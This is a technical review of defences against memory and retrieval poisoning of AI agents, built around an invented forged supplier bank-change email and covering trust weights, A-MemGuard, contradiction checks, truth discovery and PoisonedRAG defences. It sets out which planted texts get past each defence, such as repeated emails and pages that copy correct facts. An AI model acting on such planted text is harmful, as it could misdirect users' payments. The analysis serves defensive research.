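The shipped setting made no statistically significant difference. The higher weight helped, but two further tests showed why it isn't a good general solution.

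In the first test, Karunanidhi also labelled about a fifth of the genuine history untrusted, choosing only exchanges that contained none of the answers. The higher weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. This was a favourable case, because removing the untrusted text also removed a lot of irrelevant material. The second test had no attack, but Karunanidhi labelled the exchanges that contained the answers untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the agent retrieved none of the evidence for any question. It usually said it didn't know the answer, so the failure was at least visible.

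A calculation with invented similarities shows how this happens. Suppose a planted memory has a similarity of 0.85 to the question and the genuine evidence has 0.53. At the higher weight, the planted memory scores 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38. If the evidence is labeled internal, it scores 0.45 × 0.53 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.48 and outranks the planted memory, but if it is labeled untrusted, it scores only 0.24. Every internal memory gets 0.245 from its label alone, so the untrusted evidence would rank below even an internal memory with no similarity to the question. The planted memory would still outrank any internal memory with a similarity below about 0.3. The penalty therefore excludes genuine untrusted evidence more readily than text written to match the question, which probably explains why some planted memories still got through.

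Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in these conditions. To resist the attack, the trust term must outweigh a similarity advantage of 0.32. But the similarities of honest memories differ by about as much, so a penalty of that size also pushes out honest untrusted evidence. The argument is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two pairs of weights. A slightly stricter setting than the attack required, such as one that only a similarity advantage above 0.35 could overcome, might have preserved some of that evidence. However, the planted texts came from a single attempt by a language model, and an attacker who optimised the wording could have gained more than 0.32.

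The formula for the necessary advantage applies, with the appropriate numbers, to any system that adds a trust score to a similarity score. Whether a usable weight exists depends on how widely similarities vary, which in turn depends on the embedding model and the collection. Karunanidhi tested one memory product, one embedding model and one model answering the questions. The result doesn't apply to systems that use trust as a filter, or that retrieve memories by similarity and check labels only before an action. With such a check, the agent could read the note about account 9032 and tell the user about it, but couldn't use the note as grounds for paying the account.

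Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories can appear in the results, but hasn't built or tested this. In the undefended test, only three of the 15 results were planted memories, so only a limit below three would have changed them.

### Comparing what different memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for memories that disagree with the others and doesn't use trust labels. It targets attacks in which each planted memory looks harmless on its own. For example, a rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails seems sensible until the agent receives a phishing email.

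The system normally retrieves four memories for a query. For each one, a model reasons separately about how to respond and reduces the reasoning to a chain of entities and relationships. A language model then combines the four chains into a consensus plan and checks each chain against it. If a chain conflicts with the plan, the system drops the memory that produced it and stores the faulty chain in a separate "lesson memory". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one. This is meant to stop a bad decision from becoming a precedent for later ones.

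Wei and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. The ranges below cover both models and, for the first two tests, different retrieval systems.

| Attack and task | Attack success without A-MemGuard | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Records inserted directly, health-records agent | 100% | 6–36% |
| Records inserted directly, question answering | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| Records planted through ordinary queries, exam questions | 66–67% | 23–26% |

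The paper claims to cut attack success by over 95%. In the health-records test, that figure fits an earlier stage, where retrieval of planted records fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but attack success at the end of the task fell less. Without an attack, A-MemGuard usually improved accuracy on question answering but lowered it on health records in three of four configurations, in one case from 83% to 71%. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used. Retrieving eight memories instead of four reduced end-to-end attack success in one configuration from 36% to 4%, presumably because the comparison included more legitimate memories.

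Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the agent's memory is malicious. But A-MemGuard compares only the memories retrieved for one query, and an attacker can supply most of those while contributing very little to the whole store. Karunanidhi planted three memories per question, which together made up 1.2% of the collection, and a planted memory ranked first for every question. If A-MemGuard had retrieved four memories by similarity, three could easily have been planted. The consensus would then have been the false answer, and the system would have dropped the true memory as the outlier.

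A legitimate memory can also be the outlier. If Harrow Paper really has changed banks, the first note with the new account number will disagree with every older note and may be wrongly blocked. In a very small test on company policies, Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten legitimate documents and missed half of the planted ones.

More memories make the comparison more reliable only if they come from different sources. If a fraudster sends Harrow Paper's supposed new account number in three emails, the agent may save three notes that agree. Labels saved with the notes would show that all three came from the same untrusted inbox, but A-MemGuard gives each the same weight as a note from the signed record.

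## Why can a disagreement between sources reveal a forgery?

If the fraudulent email gave Harrow Paper's real account number, the money would go to Harrow Paper. To steal it, the fraudster has to give a different number, which the agent can compare with the signed supplier record. False claims meant to change an agent's actions usually have to differ from what honest sources say, so a disagreement can be a sign of forgery. But honest sources disagree too, often because one of them is out of date.

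### From documents to contradictions

A contradiction check usually has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model splits each document into short claims that can be true or false on their own. "We've moved banks, so please pay into our account ending 9032" becomes "Harrow Paper has changed banks" and "Harrow Paper's account ends in 9032".
2. **Alignment.** The system pairs claims about the same thing, such as the current account number of the same company.
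3. **Classification.** A model decides whether the claims in each pair agree, contradict each other or are unrelated. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI).
4. **Weighing.** The system takes account of attestation, the evidence of who wrote each document. If a signed record contradicts an unsigned email, that counts against the email. If two unsigned emails contradict each other, attestation doesn't favour either.

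An error in extracting claims can look like a disagreement between sources. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with eight web pages and five extraction programs. Four pages gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan, and two didn't mention it. The programs made so many mistakes that they extracted each nationality 12 times. Counting the extractions would have given a tie, although the pages favoured "American" by two to one. Current language models extract claims much more reliably, but it still makes sense to store the original sentence with each claim so that someone can check the extraction.

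### Claims that only look contradictory

Two claims can differ and both be true. The Everest and Obama pairs below come from Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. The Cleveland and Thomas Douglas pairs are based on test cases in Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, and the invoice pair is invented.

| First claim | Second claim | Why both can be true |
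|---|---|---|
| Everest is 29,029 feet high | Everest is 8,848 metres high | Different units |
| Obama was born in Honolulu | Obama was born in Hawaii | Honolulu is in Hawaii |
| An old page gives one population for Cleveland, Wisconsin | A newer page gives another | Different dates |
| The invoice is for £10,000 | The invoice is for £12,000 | The second figure includes 20% tax |
| Thomas Douglas acquired a land grant called Assiniboia | Thomas Douglas was an officer in the Bengal Army | Two people with the same name |

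Ordinary code can convert units before the comparison. Dates are harder because many documents don't give the dates when their claims were true. The system also has to identify questions that can have more than one right answer, since a book can have several authors and a supplier can have two bank accounts.

The supplier record and the email could also both be true, because the record is eight months old. They contradict each other only if the company treats the record as showing which account the supplier uses now.

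### ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to measure how well a model's answer reflects conflicts among its source documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Some older metrics treat a claim as supported if any document supports it, so a single planted page would be enough to make a false claim count as supported.

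ConflictScore produces two numbers. CS-C is the share of claims in conflict. CS-R is the average, over all claims, of

D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻),

where D⁺ is the number of documents that support the claim and D⁻ is the number that contradict it. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, four of an answer's six claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R is 0.38.

Suppose the agent answers that Harrow Paper's account ends in 9032. The email supports this and the record contradicts it, so the ratio is 1/2. If the fraudster sends three emails instead of one, the ratio falls to 1/4, and the conflict looks milder even though the evidence is no better. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. To look for forgery, a system could use the individual labels to check whether any well-attested document contradicts the claim.

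Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 cases drawn from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the cases it flagged were real conflicts. The second figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because in most of the cases without a conflict, one document supported the claim and the others were random texts about something else. In the part of the benchmark built from real web pages on disputed questions, Gemini wrongly reported a conflict in 13 of 79 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 23.

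A model that knows about a conflict may still choose the wrong side. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told models about the conflicts and let them revise their answers. The models corrected more answers than they spoiled. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

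### CoVer

CoVer, a system for checking social media posts, goes further and decides which side to believe. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe how it compares one claim with up to ten pieces of evidence:

1. A language model labels each piece as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1. The scores cover how directly it addresses the claim, whether it matches the claim's subject, time, place and numbers, how reliable its source seems, and how much factual content it has.
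2. Ordinary code averages the four scores and adds up the averages on each side. The side with the higher total wins, and a tie counts as "refuted".
3. The model checks whether the stronger evidence on the winning side really establishes the claim.
4. If the claim has passed so far, the model examines the supporting evidence once more. It rejects evidence that only repeats a rumour or concerns a different subject, time or scope.

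The matching score and the final check address the kind of false contradiction in the table above. However, source reliability makes up only a quarter of each average, and because the averages are added together, repeating a claim raises its total. Suppose the fraudster's email gets zero for reliability and full marks for everything else. It scores 0.75, and two such emails score 1.5 together. The signed record can't score more than 1, so the emails' side scores higher. By the published formulas, the two later checks then use only evidence from the higher-scoring side, which would exclude the record.

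Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on posts from X that had attracted opposing notes from the platform's volunteer fact-checkers. It judged 86.0% of them correctly, but a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 81.5%. CoVer identified 98% of the posts that should have been refuted and only 31% of those that should have been supported. Its average over the two groups was 64.5%, compared with 76.1% for Confact, an earlier system that uses ratings of each source's credibility. A payments agent with CoVer's bias would reject many genuine bank account changes.

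### How much does a contradiction prove?

Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails announcing that a supplier has a new bank account, and 300 of them are forged. The signed record still shows the old account in 99% of the forged cases. In the remaining 1%, an intruder has changed the record as well.

Suppose also that the record still shows the old account in 20% of the genuine cases. In the other 80%, the supplier has already entered the new number through a separate channel, such as a secure portal, and the finance department has signed the updated record. The record therefore contradicts 297 forged emails and 140 genuine ones. The chance that a contradicted email is forged is

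(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.297 / 0.437 ≈ 68%.

The contradiction raises the probability of forgery from 30% to 68%. If the record instead matches the email, the probability drops to about 0.5%, because only three forged emails match the record, compared with 560 genuine ones.

The result changes a great deal if the company is slow to update its records:

| Genuine changes missing from the record | Forged emails contradicted | Genuine emails contradicted | Chance that a contradicted email is forged |
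|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 297 | 140 | 68% |
| 80% | 297 | 560 | 35% |
| 100% | 297 | 700 | 30% |

In the last row, the company learns nothing from the contradiction. This case is realistic, because many companies update a supplier's record only after the supplier writes to announce a change. Every genuine announcement then contradicts the record, just as a forged one does. A contradiction is informative only if the company keeps its trusted source current with updates that arrive by a route other than the message being checked, and a stronger signature can't replace those updates.

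The chance that a contradicted email is forged also depends on how common forgeries are. If only 1% of the emails were forged and the record missed 20% of genuine changes, a contradicted email would have about a 5% chance of being forged. It could still be worth checking, because a 5% chance of losing £12,000 is an expected loss of £600, and phoning Harrow Paper on a number already on file costs far less.

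### Why copies add so little

The same reasoning applies when sources agree. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is three times as likely to assert it if it's true as if it's false. One source that asserts it raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. If four sources assert it independently, each multiplies the odds by three:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

Odds of 81:1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. But if three of the four sources copied their text from the first, they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true. The four texts together then multiply the odds by only 3, which gives a probability of 75%. Even 75% is too high if an attacker could have written the original, since an attacker will assert a false claim as readily as a true one.

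Software can sometimes detect copying from the texts alone. Li and colleagues explain that the main clue is shared mistakes, because accurate sources give the same true answers even without copying, but independent sources rarely make the same errors. For example, suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. The chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2² / 10, or 0.4%. If two sources share several wrong answers, one has probably copied from the other, or both have copied from a third.

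This method needs a history of claims, including some already known to be wrong. It is of little use for comparing two new web pages that each give one account number, and it doesn't detect copying from an accurate source. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet made it work for billions of web pages. An agent that records where each note came from can avoid some of the guesswork.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

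So far, the system has started with a trust level for each source. Truth discovery methods estimate these levels from the claims themselves. A source is reliable if its claims are mostly true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Since neither reliability nor truth is known at the start, the software gives every source the same reliability, estimates which claims are true, uses the result to update the reliabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

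TruthFinder, an early method from 2008, works this way. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) sets out, the trustworthiness T of a source is the average confidence of its claims. Before some adjustments, a claim's confidence score is

−Σ ln(1 − T),

added up over the sources that make the claim. A source with a trustworthiness of 0.9 contributes 2.30, and one with 0.5 contributes 0.69. One very reliable source therefore outweighs three mediocre ones, which contribute 2.08 together, but not four.

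Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues developed at Google, uses probabilities. If a source has accuracy A and a question has *n* possible wrong answers, the source gives its answer a weight of

nA / (1 − A).

For each answer, the software multiplies the weights of the sources that give it, then divides the product by the total for all answers to get a probability. It then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. In the nationality example, Dong and colleagues assume an accuracy of 0.6 and ten possible wrong answers, so each page has a weight of 15. The four pages for "American" give it 15⁴ = 50,625, and the two for "Kenyan" give it 15² = 225. Each of the nine answers that no page gave adds 1 to the total. "American" therefore has a probability of 99.5%, although each page is right only 60% of the time.

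The formula gives such high confidence because it assumes that sources make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the ten wrong answers. If so, four pages are very unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Attackers violate this assumption by planting the same wrong answer everywhere.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. They checked 100 of the highest-scoring websites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but the method ranked all 15 in the less accurate half. The method can therefore find accurate sources that few people link to, at least when most errors are unintentional.

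### When attackers outnumber honest sources

Truth discovery is supposed to let a reliable minority outweigh an unreliable majority. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. For Obama, two sources list Kenya and one correctly lists Hawaii. In their table, majority voting gives Kenya, while truth discovery gives Hawaii.

The table doesn't contain enough information to produce this result. Sources 2 and 3 agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about Washington and with Source 3 about Obama, and all three differ about Gandhi. Swapping Sources 2 and 3 would change the pattern of agreement only by swapping Washington and Obama. A method that starts with equal weights and uses only these claims therefore has no basis for ranking Source 2 above Source 3. It needs outside information about which source is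 better.

Attackers can make the result much worse than a tie. Suppose three sources list the bank accounts of the same suppliers. One is the company's signed record, and the other two are fraudulent web pages that give the same false account for every supplier. The software uses the formula from Knowledge-Based Trust with its usual starting accuracy of 0.8. Each supplier has only two candidate accounts, so *n* is 1 and each source starts with a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each false account gets 4 × 4 = 16 and each true one gets 4, so each false account has a probability of 16/20, or 80%. The software then lowers its estimate of the record's accuracy to 20%.

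The table compares this with a version in which the operator fixes the record's accuracy at 99%, which gives it a permanent weight of 99:

| Round | Probability of the false accounts, nothing fixed | Estimated accuracy of the record | Probability of the false accounts, record fixed at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.03% |

If no source's reliability rating is fixed, the software rates the false accounts as almost certainly true and the signed record as unreliable. Repeating the calculation makes this worse because each round uses the previous round's mistake as evidence. If the record's rating is fixed, the software rejects the two pages' accounts in the first round and then lowers the pages' reliability ratings.

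Research on honest errors also supports using some known facts. Yin and Tan (2011) argue that copied and out-of-date values often cause methods that start without verified data to fail, and that even a very small amount of such data helps. When Dong and colleagues set each source's starting accuracy by comparing it with Freebase, a collaborative database of facts, the average squared error of their probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The test answers also came largely from Freebase, so that overlap may explain some of the improvement.

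Fixing one source's accuracy isn't enough if an attacker can add as many other sources as they like. In the invented example, five fraudulent pages would start with a combined weight of 4⁵ = 1,024, against 99 for the record. Their false account would have a probability of 91% after one round and 99.9% after two. The pages outweigh the record because the formula starts unknown pages at an accuracy of 80%, before there is any evidence for it. If they started at 50%, each would have a weight of 1, and adding more of them would make no difference in the first round.

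An attacker can still earn a good reputation by publishing correct information alongside a false claim. Suppose each of two pages copies 99 correct addresses from the record and adds the same false bank account. Even if both pages start with an estimated accuracy of 50%, the addresses raise it to 98% after one round, and the false account reaches a probability of 96% in the next. This works because most truth discovery methods assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject. Li and colleagues describe methods that estimate reliability separately for each kind of claim, which would stop correct addresses from making a page's bank details more credible. The operator would still have to keep the bank details in the trusted record current.

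## Do language models weigh sources by their reliability?

Many systems leave the last step of a contradiction check to a language model. The agent puts the signed supplier record and the email into the model's input, each labeled with its source, and the model decides which account number to use. This is safe only if the model gives more weight to the more reliable source. Experiments published in 2026 show that the name attached to a claim affects a model's choice, but so do features an attacker can easily control, such as how often the claim appears.

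### A ranking of source types

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. The model had to choose between the two versions, and its training data couldn't contain the answer.

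The team measured how much naming the sources changed the choice:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. If naming a government agency for table A and a social media user for table B raises this from 50% to 60%, the model's preference for the agency is 10 points. The team averaged the result over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick a table by its position.

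All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When models could answer that the question couldn't be settled, most still picked a side in the majority of cases.

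A model can rank sources consistently and still prefer the higher-ranked ones only slightly. Gemma-3-4B, for example, favoured government agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points. The ranking also depends entirely on names, and a forger can easily invent an official-sounding one, as the researchers did with the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights".

### Repeating a claim reverses the ranking

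Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift from the original preference | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
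| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Repeated text influenced the models much more than the number of sources did, even though a second independent source adds a lot of evidence and a copy adds almost none. Based on these results, a fraudster might gain more by sending the same email twice than by getting a second person to confirm it.

Repeated claims can also override what a model learned in training. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. Accuracy fell as the number of dissenting agents grew, from 90% to 80% on questions where the model also knew the related facts well, and from 76% to 60% where it knew them poorly.

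Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore mere repetition. This reduced the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Using software to remove exact copies before the model read them would have solved the problem in this experiment. Real collections are harder because the same claim may appear in different words.

Their other remedy trains a copy of the model to answer a prompt with repeated text as the original model answers it without the repetition. The training minimises

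L = 0.2 · D(original(C), copy(C)) + 0.8 · D(original(C), copy(C_R)).

C is a prompt that shows each table once, C_R is the same prompt with one table repeated, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The part weighted 0.2 keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's, and the part weighted 0.8 penalises any change due to repetition. The team trained Gemma-3-4B on conflicts between newspapers and individuals, added a prompt about credibility, and tested it on government agencies and social media users:

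| Government agency against | Preference for government, before → after | Shift caused by repeating the other claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.6 points |
| A social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

Subtracting the shift from the preference gives the preference that remains after one repetition. Before the remedy, the model preferred the repeated claim in both rows. Afterwards, it preferred the government agency's claim by about 12 points over the unsourced claim, but by only about 2 over the social media user's, so a third copy might have reversed that result. The team tested the remedy on only this one small model.

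### Do models distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones?

An invented newspaper has no track record, so a test of actual reliability needs real sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 news sites to test 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in nearly 670,000 trials. They took each site's reliability from a published score that combines several organisations' ratings, and its popularity from a measure based on PageRank.

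In each trial, the model first gave its own answer, P₁, to a numerical question. The researchers then told it that a certain site had given the answer as C, and it gave a new answer, P₂. C was the true answer, T, multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Reliable and unreliable sites were equally likely to give a false claim, so the researchers could separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

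They measured two correlations, each of which can range from −1 to 1:

- **Source discernment** is the correlation between the size of the change, |P₁ − P₂|, and the site's reliability.
- **Truth discernment** is the correlation between the size of the change and |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer.

The table gives the results for five of the models. The third column is the share of comparisons in which the more reliable of two sites changed the answer more, with ties counted as half. The last column is the share of trials in which a model that first answered correctly kept its answer when shown a false claim.

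| Model | Source discernment | Reliable site had more effect | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | 51% | −0.01 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |

Reliability had almost no effect on any of the 13 models. Across all of them, the size of the change correlated only very weakly with reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Popularity is a poor substitute for reliability, since Dong and colleagues found many accurate sites with a low PageRank.

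The correlations may hide a modest effect of reliability because they pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size. A change of 10 is large for a teacher-to-pupil ratio but negligible for a large economic statistic. The third column avoids this problem by comparing sites only on the same question and with the same error in the claim. It is still barely above the 50% expected by chance, so the main finding holds.

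Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are better at recognising true claims but no better at recognising reliable sources. Their evidence on size is mixed. The larger model had significantly higher source discernment in two of the four pairs they compared, though by less than 0.03 each time. The evidence on newer models is clearer, with truth discernment rising from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

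A model might reasonably discount these claims because it had only the user's word that the site had made them. The team therefore told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that the models themselves had searched the web and found the claim on the site. Source discernment didn't change significantly in either model.

### Asking for a rating first

In another version of the test, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then to change its answer more for reliable sites than unreliable ones. Source discernment rose to 0.089, about three times the overall figure but still very low.

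The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the published reliability scores, so the models had some information about reliability that they hardly used without the prompt. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore rated many sites inaccurately and didn't consistently use their own ratings.

The 0.46 may be too high, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim. A model that judges a claim implausible may give the site a low rating and also leave its answer unchanged. The rating would then reflect the model's judgment of the claim rather than of the site. Asking for ratings before showing any claims would avoid this.

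A model's stated ratings of sources can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflict to resolve. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer contradicted the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend the rating prompt as an easy improvement. That seems fair for a system that answers questions, but the prompt would be a weak safeguard for a payment. They also asked models to update their answers by a Bayesian procedure, which increased source discernment but made the models give up correct answers more often.

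### Can a model rank source types and still ignore reliability?

The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different distinctions. A model can tell the type of a source from its name, for example that "@GrantedMortal7505" is not a government agency. But to tell a careful news site from a careless one, it has to know about those particular sites and use that knowledge. A model could therefore always rank newspapers above strangers while treating all newspapers alike.

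The study designs are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Schuster and colleagues invented their sources, so the ranking couldn't be checked against actual reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites, so a ranking of source types couldn't affect their results. The tasks also differed. In one, the model was asked to choose between two documents, and in the other, to revise its own answer after seeing information from a single site. Comparing two sources may be easier for a model than deciding how far to believe one.

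A difference between the models can't be the whole explanation, because both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A more direct test would be to put real news sites of differing reliability into Schuster and colleagues' tables.

For Harrow Paper, the results suggest that a model would probably favour a "signed finance record" over an "email from an unknown sender" if the prompt used those words, but they give little reason to expect the model to notice that one of two similar-looking supplier portals is untrustworthy.

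### Newer evidence and tool outputs

The email to Harrow Paper's customer has another advantage over the signed record because it arrived eight months later. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested how models use the age of evidence. They gave seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a series of numerical risk readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion. Each model had to predict whether the risk would be high or low a minute after the last reading. The researchers generated the data, so they knew which source was right.

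When one source covered a later period, most models reliably followed that source, which was always the correct one. Models did worse when both sources covered the same period and one had a sign of unreliability. Either the summary had a note saying that its underlying data was partly corrupted, or the researchers had removed half the values from the readings.

Carletti and colleagues conclude that models follow recency more consistently than stated reliability. Their tests support this, but the signs of unreliability were weaker clues than the timestamps. A later reading bears directly on what will happen next, whereas missing values don't make the remaining ones false. The study also never tested a case in which the newer source was wrong. In a forgery, the newer source is usually the wrong one, because an attacker can always send something newer than the record.

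The models did worst when the prompt included a forecast from a tool. The prompt stated that the tool had analysed the same observations the model had been given, so the forecast added no new evidence. The forecast was always wrong, but the Qwen3 and Gemma models often followed it, and some had near-zero accuracy when the observations came first in the prompt. Llama and Mistral models followed it much less often.

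In all the tests, the evidence that came last tended to have more influence. If an agent checks the supplier record and then opens its inbox, the email may therefore influence its decision more than the record does, because the model reads the email last.

### How search agents handle conflicts

These experiments use short, artificial prompts. For evidence from a working product, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All 256 had already passed an automatic test of whether the answer was correct. The team then applied up to six checks to each answer and stopped at the first failure:

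1. A central claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources trace back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer attributes each side of the conflict to its source. If there is no conflict, the check is whether the answer claims as much as the sources support and no more.
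6. In a conflict, the answer takes account of the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Failed check 1 or 2 | 27 (10.5%) |
| Cited sources that weren't independent | 85 (33.2%) |
| Missed a conflict | 32 (12.5%) |
| Failed check 5 or 6 | 27 (10.5%) |
| Passed every check | 85 (33.2%) |

A third of these correct answers therefore cited several pages that offered little more support than one page would. The 12.5% figure understates how often the assistant missed a conflict, because the team didn't look for conflicts in the 112 answers that had failed an earlier check. The assistant missed a conflict in 22% of the 144 answers that reached the fourth check.

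Zhao and colleagues also had three open-weight models write new answers from the same documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, failed one of the first three checks in 52% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 70%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 84%.

The team's benchmark, CSEG-Bench, tests whether a model can judge such answers. For each of its 1,160 answers, the model must say which check the answer fails first, if any. GLM-5.3-Flash was right 87% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76% and Gemma-4-31B at most 30%. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 60% at its lowest reasoning setting to 50% at its highest. After training on similar examples, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters reached 84%.

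Zhao and colleagues used this small judge to train Qwen3-8B to write better-supported answers. They used a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade answers to 512 questions, and the share of answers that passed at least the first four checks rose from 19% to 40%. Most of the gain came from better citations. Among the answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% (63 of 161) to 35% (110 of 316).

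CSEG-Bench covers newer models than the other studies, but mostly tests them as judges of other models' answers. A model that can spot a neglected conflict in another model's answer may still neglect one in its own work. Zhao and colleagues did not score GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which they used only to verify the benchmark's labels. The tests of repetition used models from early 2025 or before and required them to choose without step-by-step reasoning. The newest models tested for sensitivity to real sites' reliability were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

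## How well do contradiction checks catch forged documents, and which forgeries get past them?

Because repeated claims influence models so strongly, many defenses try to remove forged documents before the model reads them. Researchers usually test these defenses against *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 attack that plants five texts for each question it targets. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The five texts for one question made up only about 0.0002% of the database, which held 2,681,468 genuine texts, but they can still fill most of the five or ten places in the search results.

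Most defenses compare the retrieved documents with each other and accept the version that most of them support. A-MemGuard does the same with an agent's memories. An anchored method instead compares each document with a source the operator already trusts, such as Harrow Paper's signed supplier record.

### RobustRAG

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early majority method. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and software combines the answers. In one version, the software keeps only the keywords that appear in enough of the answers. A planted document can spoil only the answer drawn from it, however persuasive it is. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the final answer will stay correct if the attacker plants no more than a set number of documents.

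In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared RobustRAG with their own defense. They planted one PoisonedRAG text among the ten retrieved for each question and tested three small open models. The table shows averages over the three models. "Attack success" is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, and "accuracy" is the share answered correctly without an attack.

| Question set | Measure | No defense | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
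|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Attack success | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| | Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| HotpotQA | Attack success | 57% | 29% | 9% |
| | Accuracy | 73% | 56% | 66% |
| MS-MARCO | Attack success | 33% | 7% | 6% |
| | Accuracy | 82% | 81% | 76% |

When one of the ten documents was planted, the attack still succeeded against RobustRAG on 29% of the HotpotQA questions. These questions need facts from two documents, so a model that reads one document at a time often can't answer them. A planted document that states a complete answer then has few competing answers, which probably explains the result. Perhaps only one or two of the nine honest documents contained any answer to the question.

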